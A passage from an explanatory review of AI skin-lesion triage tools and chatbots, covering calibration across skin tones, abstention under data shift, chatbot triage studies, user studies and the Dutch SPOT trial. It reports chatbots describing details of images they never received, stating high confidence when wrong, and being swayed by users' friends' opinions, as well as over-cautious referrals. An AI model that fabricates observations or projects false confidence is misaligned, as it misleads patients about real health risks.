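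These studies often include too few people with the darkest skin to reveal a gap in performance. Rikhye and colleagues found no link between skin type and accuracy, but only ten of the patients who took their own photos were recorded as type V or VI. The model's accuracy for that group could plausibly have been anywhere from 35% to 97%. Guha Roy and colleagues' best detector ranked 94% of pairs correctly for types V and VI, but on only 28 known and 18 unseen cases. Dominique and colleagues had too few images of types IV to VI to test calibration for those skin types.

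An overall calibration figure can also hide a serious error. If 5% of users have dark skin and the model's probabilities are off by ten percentage points for them but perfect for everyone else, the average error is half a percentage point. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends that researchers report calibration error separately for each group.

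Referring the patient to a doctor doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) points out that skin tone can change how a condition looks and whether a doctor recognises it. An app that refers someone with dark skin should send the doctor what the person reported as well as the photo.

### What happens to abstention under shift?

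An app could try to limit errors on unfamiliar cases by abstaining more often. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that advises a biopsy, advises against one or sends the image to a radiologist. The strategy partly worked. On images from the collection used to develop it, the system sent 31% to radiologists and had a calibration error of 1.4%. On a second collection, it sent 84% to radiologists, but its calibration error rose to 19%.

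Prevalence was part of the difference, since 71% of the nodules were malignant in the first collection and 38% in the second. But the system also got worse at ranking malignant nodules above benign ones, which a change in prevalence alone wouldn't cause. It ranked 94% of pairs correctly in the first collection and 79% in the second. In a hospital, this failure mainly creates extra work, but a skin app that behaved the same way would have no useful advice for most of its users.

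Abstention can also fail without any such warning. Mahbub and colleagues found that their cropping score for chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.52 with the model's error on familiar images but 0.03 on a very different collection, where abstaining on the highest scores would have been little better than abstaining at random. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that selective classifiers become "over-confidently wrong" when the data differ from what they were trained on, in tests that included cancer images from a different hospital system. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the guarantee of conformal prediction also failed, both when the images changed and when the mix of diagnoses did.

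### Three possible safeguards

An app could refer everyone whose photo looks unlike the model's training data. Suppose 10,000 people use a model whose listed conditions account for 80% of cases. Its detector flags 80% of people with unlisted conditions and 30% of those with listed ones, roughly as good as Guha Roy and colleagues' best detector. It would flag 4,000 people, of whom 1,600 have an unlisted condition. In their test set, about 7% of the unseen cases were conditions that could cause permanent harm or death if untreated. At that rate, about 110 of the 4,000 people flagged (2.7%) would have an unlisted condition that serious.

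That may justify a visit, but the rule becomes less useful as the model covers more cases. If the list covered 95% of cases, the same detector would flag 3,250 people, and only 0.8% of them would have a dangerous unlisted condition. Having a dermatologist review the flagged photos remotely would cost less than sending all of those people to a clinic, but it would still need funding. Neither approach helps people whose rare disease looks like a listed condition, because the detector wouldn't flag them.

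**Group-specific cut-offs.** If a model gives melanomas on dark skin scores that are too low, developers can use a lower cut-off for that group. This compensates for the low scores without changing the level of risk that leads to a referral. It also leads to more unneeded visits for the group the model already serves worst. If raising sensitivity from 75% to 90% reduced specificity from 80% to 60%, the share of healthy people referred would double from 20% to 40%.

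Developers also need enough cancers from each group to set the cut-off. Catching 18 of 20 cancers gives a sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The groups are also questionable. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* points out that the Fitzpatrick scale measures how skin reacts to sunlight, not its colour. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) found that measures of fairness changed with the way researchers divided skin colours into groups. Two people with almost the same skin colour could be put in different groups and get different advice. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) avoids grouping people during training by treating skin tone as a continuous scale.

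An app can ask about warning signs such as rapid growth, bleeding, fever or severe pain, and refer anyone who reports one, whatever the photo shows. The answers can reveal danger that the image model misses. Han and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which doctors treating patients correctly identified the tumour type in 68.1% of cases, compared with 37.7% for doctors judging the same cases in an image-based test. The treating doctors could also examine the patient, so questions alone would close only part of that gap.

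Applying a fixed rule to these answers seems safer than relying on the model to weigh them. When Dolphin and Knowles gave three chatbot models details such as symptoms and their duration, one model's diagnoses matched dermatologists' more often on every measure, while another's matched less often on every measure. The study used only 78 cases and tested diagnosis, not referral, but it shows that extra information can make a model worse at diagnosing from a photo.

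This rule would again cause false alarms, since people scratch harmless moles and make them bleed. If 5% of people with harmless spots reported a red flag, the rule would refer nearly 500 of every 10,000 users unnecessarily, though the app would have referred some of them anyway. Some cancers produce no red flag until late. More than half of the melanomas in Sohail and Kavaklieva's series had been present for over a year, so asking whether a spot is new would have missed many of them. Someone whose pink bump passes every check should still hear which changes to watch for and how soon to act on them.

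## Do general chatbots know when to send someone to a doctor?

A general chatbot can ask whether a bump has grown or bled, and it isn't limited to a fixed list of diseases. But it produces its answers differently from the classifiers in most skin apps, which makes a referral threshold harder to apply.

A vision-language model has three main parts. An image encoder turns the photo into lists of numbers, a small connecting network converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the reply. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, using the question, the image and the reply so far to calculate a probability for every possible next piece.

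A chatbot calculates probabilities of words, not of diseases. If the woman with the blurred mole asks how sure it is that the mole is harmless, it writes "80%" the same way it writes the rest of the sentence. Nothing in that process ensures that 80% of such moles are harmless. Developers can't simply correct the figure with temperature scaling either, because the model doesn't produce a logit for each condition.

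### Confidence stated in words

In September 2026, Dolphin and Knowles reported how three low- and mid-priced models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) did on SCIN, the set of photos collected through Google search ads. For each of 78 cases, they set aside one of the three dermatologists who had reviewed it, then compared that dermatologist's list of possible conditions, and each model's list, with the lists from the other two dermatologists.

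The dermatologist's list shared at least one condition with a colleague's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini, 57% for Claude and 55% for GPT-4o-mini. The strictest measure was whether the first choice matched the colleagues' combined first choice. The dermatologist and Gemini both scored 29% on this, Claude 22% and GPT-4o-mini 17%. The dermatologist's score is low partly because the selection favoured cases on which the dermatologists were undecided. Claude's score would have been about five points higher if the researchers could have matched all its diagnoses to SCIN's categories.

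The best of these cheap models came close to a dermatologist at naming conditions, but the models' confidence ratings were much less useful. Each model rated its confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Across 318 cases with usable photos, all three models gave their top diagnosis an average rating between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings hardly varied from case to case.

The chatbots' confidence ratings were also only weakly correlated with how hard a case was, as measured by the dermatologists' own confidence. The correlation was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. Even for Claude, difficulty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings (0.18 squared).

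Suppose a developer tells an app to refer anyone whose diagnosis gets a low rating. The average ratings are about what a model would produce if it answered 4 in 85% of cases and 5 in the rest. With those answers, referring people whose rating is below 4 would refer nobody. The next possible cut-off, below 5, would refer 85% of users, with little regard to which cases were hard.

Across all the diagnoses a model listed, including its second and third choices, those with higher ratings were more likely to match a dermatologist's. The models probably rated their first choices higher than their later ones, which helps to rank the diagnoses for one person but not to decide which people need a doctor. As with a classifier, even a well-calibrated rating of the top diagnosis wouldn't give the chance of melanoma.

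Dolphin and Knowles measured agreement with dermatologists, who can be wrong, and left out the most expensive models. But larger models also have this problem in text. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how urgently people with mental health problems needed care. Most of the tests took place in March 2026. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, although nearly half of the answers were wrong. They were also highly confident in all 23 answers that rated an emergency as less urgent than it was.

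### Answers that don't depend on the photo

A chatbot can also base its answer on the question and ignore the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested this in *Mirage* (2026) by asking models about images without supplying them. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt.

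In one experiment, researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a skin photo without attaching one. Across this and four other kinds of medical image, serious conditions such as melanoma were among its most common diagnoses, but it also often answered "normal". A user whose photo fails to upload could therefore be needlessly frightened or falsely reassured, without learning from either reply that the chatbot had received no photo.

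On six widely used tests with questions about images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual score when researchers removed the images. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a chatbot can read a photo of a mole.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Developers penalise a model according to how little probability it gave to the right answer. The researchers show that the best possible model that ignores images incurs an average penalty only slightly higher than one that uses them, if the question already gives the answer away. The difference is

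*H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image)

where *H* is the entropy that remains once the model knows what stands after the bar. Suppose 98% of the moles in a training set are harmless. A model that never looks and always gives "harmless" a 98% probability has an average penalty of 0.098, so perfect use of the photos could save it at most that much. If half the moles were cancers, the saving could be 0.69. Training on a realistic mix of moles therefore gives a model less reason to look at each one.

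The second part of their explanation is that training sets rarely pair a question with a blank or unrelated picture, so models get little training in declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues showed ten open models the same questions with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind, and trained them to decline the last three. The share of unsupported answers on blank or wrong images fell from between 45% and 88%, depending on the model, to between 3% and 18%.

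After the training, blank images no longer misled the models. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, which for a skin app would be a photo of a different mole. The training also made the models decline some valid images. In four training runs of one model, which differed only in their random starting point, the share of valid images declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

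A developer who can't retrain a chatbot could add a separate check. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes one that tests whether an image suits the question before the chatbot's answer reaches the user. It sorts images into three groups: related, unrelated, and blank or noisy.

In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered up the main lesion in 200 skin photos and asked MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model from Google, for a diagnosis. The model should have declined every time, but it named a condition in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, and supported its answers with details that weren't in the images.

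When the researchers told the model to describe what it could see before deciding, it abstained in 72% of cases, up from 12%. That is a large gain from a change of wording, but the model still diagnosed 56 people from pictures that didn't show the skin problem. Testing on masked images also can't show how often the new instruction makes the model decline a usable photo.

MedGemma's encoder misses things, but the model evidently also loses some of the photo's information between the encoder and the answer. When Wang and colleagues tested the encoder separately by having it match each image to the name of a condition, it did better than the full model on all four collections they compared, by about ten percentage points on average. Asking for a description first increased the model's attention to the image by 30% to 40%, which may be why it helped.

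MedGemma-4B is far smaller than the leading chatbots, so the 88% figure is weak evidence about them. The type of error matters more. A default diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma would at least send most people to a doctor, though too slowly for anyone with a melanoma. If the model defaulted to "harmless mole" instead, it would reassure people without having examined anything.

### The ChatGPT Health test

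The best-known test of a chatbot's advice on when to see a doctor used written cases and no photos. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 9–11 January 2026, the same month OpenAI launched it to a limited group. It ran on a version of GPT-5-mini at the time. They published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

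The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results or examination findings. Each of the 60 cases had 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each of the 960 resulting prompts. Three doctors had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

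For half the cases, the doctors considered only one answer correct:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Too urgent or not urgent enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 7%, in either direction |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 23%, in either direction |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% not urgent enough |

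ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, advising care within 24 to 48 hours. In an asthma case, it noted signs that the patient's breathing was failing but still advised waiting.

Those 64 responses, however, came from only four cases covering two conditions. Asthma attacks produced 28 of the 33 errors. The other five came from the 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for an under-triage rate of 16%. In an additional test of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, but better evidence that it had trouble when the danger lay in how a condition was likely to develop.

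ChatGPT Health was often too cautious with patients who could safely stay at home. When they described only symptoms, it recommended a doctor 95% of the time, but when they also gave test results, that fell to 34%. Most people at home don't have test results, so the first figure is probably closer to ordinary use. ChatGPT Health sent none of these low-risk patients to an emergency department and mostly suggested a scheduled appointment, although Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) incorrectly reported that 65% of them were told to seek immediate care.

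The opinions of friends and family strongly affected the advice in borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. With a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", the advice changed in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% without one. Such remarks multiplied the odds of a change by an estimated 11.7, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6.

Some of the remarks were falsely alarming, and only just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. The remarks had no significant effect in the clear cases. Still, people often repeat what their family thinks, and someone who adds that her husband isn't worried about her mole has given the chatbot no evidence about the mole. A separate test would be needed to find out whether such remarks also change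 advice based on photos.

Normal blood results, a different sort of reassurance, affected the banner that links users to a suicide crisis line, though they had no bearing on the danger. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the prompt also included the normal results. Across seven such scenarios, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 cases, and more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

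OpenAI responded that it welcomes independent research, according to *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*. The January results don't cover the newer models that OpenAI described when it opened the feature to US users in July. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* says the researchers plan to test updated versions.

### How the question changes the result

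The most detailed criticism of the test is about its format. The prompt made ChatGPT Health choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and answer without asking questions. People don't usually consult a chatbot that way. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 60 cases, without the variations in race, sex or family opinion. It used four combinations of wording and answer format and kept the medical facts the same.

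| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| A patient's own style | Letter | 84% | 21% |

The format made little difference overall but a large difference in the emergencies. The chatbots' replies were less alarming than the 50% figure, even though it looks like a confirmation of the original result. For ketoacidosis without test results, they typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, also acted as judges. They scored many of these replies as "within 24–48 hours" on a scale that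 had no level for same-day care.

By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers advised more urgent care if something the chatbot hadn't been told was true, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. A real user could reply and the chatbot could then revise its advice, but neither the original test nor the retest allowed for that.

Requiring a chatbot to answer with a letter can also make it look worse than it is. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in words. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts with letters and all 25 with words. On the original cases, scores were higher with letters, so neither format reliably gives the higher score.

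These results don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test it because it wasn't available in their region, and nobody knows how it would have answered in free text. Their reviewing physician disagreed that the asthma case needed an emergency department, but the three doctors in the original study had agreed that it did, and guidelines supported them. Each format also produced a new answer, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

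The criticism does apply to any claim that a chatbot misses a particular percentage of emergencies. For a patient, "be seen today, and go to emergency if your ketones are high" can be better advice than a letter, if she has a ketone meter and uses it. If she doesn't, the final part of the instruction, to go if she can't check, protects her.

### Tests of newer models

Later tests found fewer missed emergencies, though they covered different diseases. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 15 chatbots gave 415 responses to psychiatric emergencies, of which 23 (5.5%) under-triaged the person, always by one level, by recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. These responses often noted that the person was getting much worse but treated the absence of active suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

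Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. When someone needed an assessment within a week, they gave the right level of urgency only 20% of the time. ChatGPT Health showed the reverse pattern and was most accurate in the middle of the scale. The difference may come from the subject or from the instructions, which described the task as psychiatric triage.

The task was also easier than it would be in practice. Another language model wrote the patients' messages, which contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words. Few people in a crisis would supply all that unprompted. The "correct" levels are also disputable, because pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

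The most recent models in these text-only tests answered questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 responses from each of three chatbots. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Among each chatbot's 50 high-risk responses, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. Over-triage was low for all three, at 5% to 7%, unlike in the psychiatric test.

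ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is based on only 50 high-risk responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Models from the same period still differ enough to matter, so a user can't assume that one chatbot's advice is as safe as another's, even if both sound equally sure.

None of these triage tests involved photos. The closest evidence on images is Lynch's test, in which two chatbots missed an ear melanoma. Even a chatbot that recommends urgent care for melanoma can fail to refer a patient if it doesn't recognise the melanoma. Good results on written cases don't rule out this failure, because someone has already put the important signs into words.

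### A chatbot that asks first

Google has tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that gathers information before giving an opinion. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, and uses both to choose its next question. It then summarises the information it has gathered, and the patient can correct the summary before AMIE suggests any diagnoses.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, using Gemini 2.5 models, on patients of a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. The patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in October 2026.

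Of the 100 people who completed a chat, 98 also attended their appointment. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of these cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for safety. Other doctors compared AMIE's management plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and less costly.

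The study hardly tested referral, because every patient already had an appointment and clinic staff had screened out anyone who seemed to need emergency care. AMIE's management plans, which would have contained its advice on what to do, went into a research file that neither patients nor their doctors saw. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out that the study also excluded mental health problems and had no comparison group. Google's parent company funded the study.

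An early version of the paper lists three small interventions by supervisors, two of which concerned emergencies. In one, the doctor asked further questions to rule out an urgent condition, which the patient turned out not to have. In the other, the doctor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, which AMIE had not made clear enough. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the published version reports one invented statement and five chats to which doctors added clinical information. A doctor also rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE's mention of a possible cancer had made the patient anxious.

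The researchers say that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". The small sample supports that caution. With no safety stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If 1% of a chatbot's users had an emergency and it missed 5% of those, roughly the rate in the psychiatric test, it would miss one emergency in every 2,000 conversations. A study of 100 chats would probably not include any of these missed emergencies.

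## What do people do with the advice?

Advice to see a doctor helps only if the person understands it and goes. Researchers often test this by asking people to imagine an illness and say what they would do, which is quick and puts nobody at risk. A few have checked medical records or insurance claims to see what care people actually got. Intentions and behaviour can differ a good deal, so it matters which one a study measured.

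### Naming a condition and choosing what to do

Google's experiment with its condition-matching tool mainly tested understanding. All 2,345 participants were Americans who had looked for information about a skin problem in the past year. Each reviewed about five real cases, with photos and a short medical history, and answered as if the skin were their own.

The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One used ordinary web search or other familiar sources. Another used the AI tool. The third used the same screens, but the suggested conditions came from a panel of dermatologists. This allowed Sayres and Liu to see how much a model that always agreed with experts would help. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) gives the main results:

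| | Usual sources | AI's suggestions | Dermatologists' suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offered a name for the condition | 41% | 62% | 62% |
| Named it correctly | 8% | 23% | 36% |
| Chose the right next step | 60% | No significant change | 63% |

The third group's results suggest that a more accurate model would do little to improve people's decisions. Even when shown the dermatologists' own list, people chose the right next step only about three percentage points more often than those using web search. The tool's notes probably explain some of this, because dermatologists wrote them about each condition in general, without considering how severe it was in the pictured case. Knowing that a rash is eczema doesn't tell someone whether it is severe enough to need a doctor that week.

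The AI group also chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have in 30% of cases, compared with 27% for the web searchers. The difference is small but in the dangerous direction. One possible reason is that the wrong name for a condition can still reassure someone. Subtracting the correct names from all the names offered leaves wrong names in 39% of the AI group's answers and 33% of the web searchers'. The tool therefore produced more wrong names as well as more right ones, and someone who wrongly settles on a mild condition has a reason to wait. This explanation is a guess, since the published figures don't show whether the people with the wrong names were the ones who chose to wait.

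Sayres and Liu also describe a study of 110 people in California who used a Google app on their own skin problems. The app made them much more likely to name their condition, though most still couldn't. They relied heavily on comparing their skin with the textbook pictures. All of them saw a clinician straight afterwards, so the study can't show who would have sought care based on the app alone.

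### What gets lost in a conversation

A chatbot can give advice about the individual case, which Google's tool did not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether this helps people choose the right care. They gave 1,298 British adults scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

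The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right care about 44% of the time at best. They chose care no better than people without a chatbot, who were significantly better at naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

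Some of the loss occurred because people gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 people supplied more later. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario.

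About half the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition listed no relevant condition in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 39% were right, so they could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide if it is about the same in easy and hard cases, as Dolphin and Knowles found with skin photos.

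The researchers repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports that these simulated patients chose the right care 57% of the time, and that their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a reason to be cautious about triage tests in which a language model writes the patient's messages, including the psychiatric test in which 15 chatbots missed few emergencies.

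The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing facts, which would reduce the first loss. It is less clear that they would reduce the second, because a more knowledgeable model can still list several possibilities and leave people to choose. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache of that kind might describe it more fully and read the answer more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either.

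### Who stands behind the advice

People who can't judge advice on its merits may go by who gave it. *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel. Each person read four imaginary results from a skin-cancer app. The risk was high in some and low in others, and the advice came either from AI alone or from AI with a teledermatologist, a dermatologist who reviews photos remotely. The researchers asked roughly half the participants to imagine being worried about a spot, and the rest to imagine being curious about it.

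Average trust on a 0–100 scale was 77 with the teledermatologist and 66 without. The odds that people intended to follow the advice were 1.7 times as high with the teledermatologist. For example, if 70% of people intended to follow advice from AI alone, about 80% would intend to follow it with the teledermatologist.

The rating itself had a larger effect. The odds of intending to follow the advice were 2.9 times as high for a high-risk rating as for a low-risk one, and this difference was greater among people who imagined being worried. People seem more willing to believe a warning than an all-clear. If they behave the same way in real life, many who get a low rating will see a doctor anyway. That would limit the harm from wrong all-clears, but also the savings from correct ones.

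The participants were only saying what they would do about imaginary moles. Their average age was 62, a fifth had already had skin cancer, and two-thirds of the panel didn't respond. Younger people who download an app out of curiosity might react differently. A separate survey reached a similar result about human involvement in general. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit, but the AI's accuracy mattered more to them.

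Greater trust protects people only if supervision also makes the advice better. SkinVision's records from 2019, when teledermatologists checked every photo, suggest that it can. In their study of insurance claims, Smak Gregoor and colleagues report that these reviewers changed 34% of the app's high ratings to low, and 2.8% of its low ratings to high. If the reviewers were usually right, they removed many false alarms and caught some cancers the app had missed. But users saw the app's rating immediately, and the correction could take 48 hours, so someone with a high rating might already have booked an appointment before it was corrected.

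### Hedges, warnings and reminders

The reviewers' messages told the user plainly to see a doctor urgently, to see one within four weeks, to keep an eye on the spot without worrying, or to take another picture. Chatbot replies are often less clear. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' triage advice, points out that a reply can contain sound medical information and still hide what the person should do next. In its example, the reply to a dizzy person puts the only step needed at that point, a question about the symptoms, at the end.

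A hedge such as "probably harmless, but see a doctor if you are concerned" contains two instructions and leaves the reader to pick one, and the Oxford results suggest that people pick badly. A coloured label without an instruction is also unclear, because a user who sees amber still doesn't know whether to book an appointment this week or next month. A standard disclaimer at the end of every reply is no more informative than telling everyone to see a doctor. These are inferences from how people handled other advice, so a developer would have to test the actual wording on users.

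Sangers, Wakkee and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 17 Dutch GPs and 16 dermatologists for *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population*. The doctors thought an app should not name a disease or describe how serious it might be, because this could frighten people. They preferred a risk indication, perhaps as advice on whether to see a doctor. One GP suggested neutral wording that just tells the user to discuss the spot with their doctor.

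Neutral wording could spare many people needless worry, since most flagged spots are harmless. But someone with a melanoma might read it as a routine suggestion and wait for months. Adding a deadline would probably solve this. For example, "Have a doctor look at this spot within two weeks" gives a clear time limit without suggesting a diagnosis.

Safety-netting advice is harder to follow, because people have to remember which changes matter and act on them months later. Walter, Pannebakker and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a Skin Self-monitoring Smartphone Application on Time to Physician Consultation*, tested whether reminders would help, using medical records to see what people did. They recruited 238 patients with a raised risk of melanoma from English general practices. All had a short talk with a nurse. The control group discussed leaflets on sun protection and the signs of skin cancer,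 and the other group got an app that prompted them every month to check their skin for changes but didn't rate the spots.

Over the next year, 25 people with the app and 26 without it saw their GP about their skin. There was no sign that the app made people more likely to go, but the trial was too small to be sure, and the true effect on the number of visits could plausibly have been anything from a 44% fall to a 66% rise. The researchers also wanted to know whether people with the app went sooner after noticing a change, but only 19 of the 51 who saw a GP returned the questionnaire. The app didn't make people more anxious.

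The trial suggests that a developer shouldn't count on notifications to bring people back, and that the harm from a missed cancer may be higher than an optimistic calculation assumes. It doesn't show that safety-netting is useless, because the control group also learned the warning signs. The trial compared a monthly prompt with a good conversation with a nurse, and a consumer app that reassures someone has usually offered neither.

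### A randomised trial of free access

The best evidence on actual care comes from SPOT, a Dutch trial that tested what happens when an insurer offers people SkinVision for free. Researchers invited about 226,000 adults insured with DSW, a non-profit insurer in the Rotterdam area, and 19,009 joined between August and December 2021. A randomly chosen three-fifths of those who joined got free access to the app for a year. The rest got their usual care, and MDedge reports that participants were told to see their GP about any spot that worried them.

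After 12 months, the researchers compared everyone offered the app with everyone in the control group, whether or not they had used it. These are the main results from *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, with the melanoma figures from MDedge:

| Within 12 months | Offered the app | Usual care | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% | No |
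| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | No |
| Insurance claim for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% | Yes |
| Average cost per person | €63 | €47 | Yes |

For every 1,000 people offered the app, about 13 more had a claim for a benign lesion. About four more were diagnosed with skin cancer, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from one fewer to eight or nine more. If four is right, the extra cost is roughly €4,000 per additional cancer. The trial can't confirm that the app led to any additional cancers being found. Its evidence on melanoma is even weaker because, judging by the percentages, there were only about 50 cases in the two groups together.

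People offered the app also had more surgery. Money and scars are only part of the burden, which also includes ordinary GP visits. The trial's entry in Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch register of medical research, lists operations by GPs among its outcomes, but not these visits. The count of benign lesions would not include someone who got a high rating, saw a GP and went home reassured.

The register also shows that the researchers had expected a different result: more diagnoses of skin cancer and fewer claims for benign lesions. Presumably they thought that people with harmless spots would get a low rating and stay at home. But the app can prevent visits only among people who would otherwise have seen a doctor. When an insurer offers an app to all its customers, many will photograph spots they had been ignoring, and each false alarm about those spots adds worry and perhaps a visit.

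Doctors may find it hard to avoid referring a patient once an app has given a worrying result. The GPs in Sangers and colleagues' focus groups feared that patients with such a result would refuse to be reassured and insist on seeing a specialist. One dermatologist had received referral letters that mentioned the app's rating but gave little sign that the GP had formed an opinion.

A small pilot shows that the rating can influence GPs too. In *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (2023), Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues asked GPs to examine patients before looking at SkinVision's rating. In 45 completed consultations, the rating never changed a GP's diagnosis, but it changed the treatment plan five times. One GP unnecessarily cut out a harmless growth after seeing a high rating. Another referred a patient because of a high rating, and the dermatologist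 found a precancerous lesion.

### How far to trust the trial

Within the year, 6.7% of the people who joined SPOT were diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancerous lesion, compared with 2.4% of those who didn't respond to the invitation. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, told a congress in 2026 that taking part may have prompted people in the control group to have their spots checked. If so, the trial underestimates how many cancers the app would find among people who weren't in a skin cancer study.

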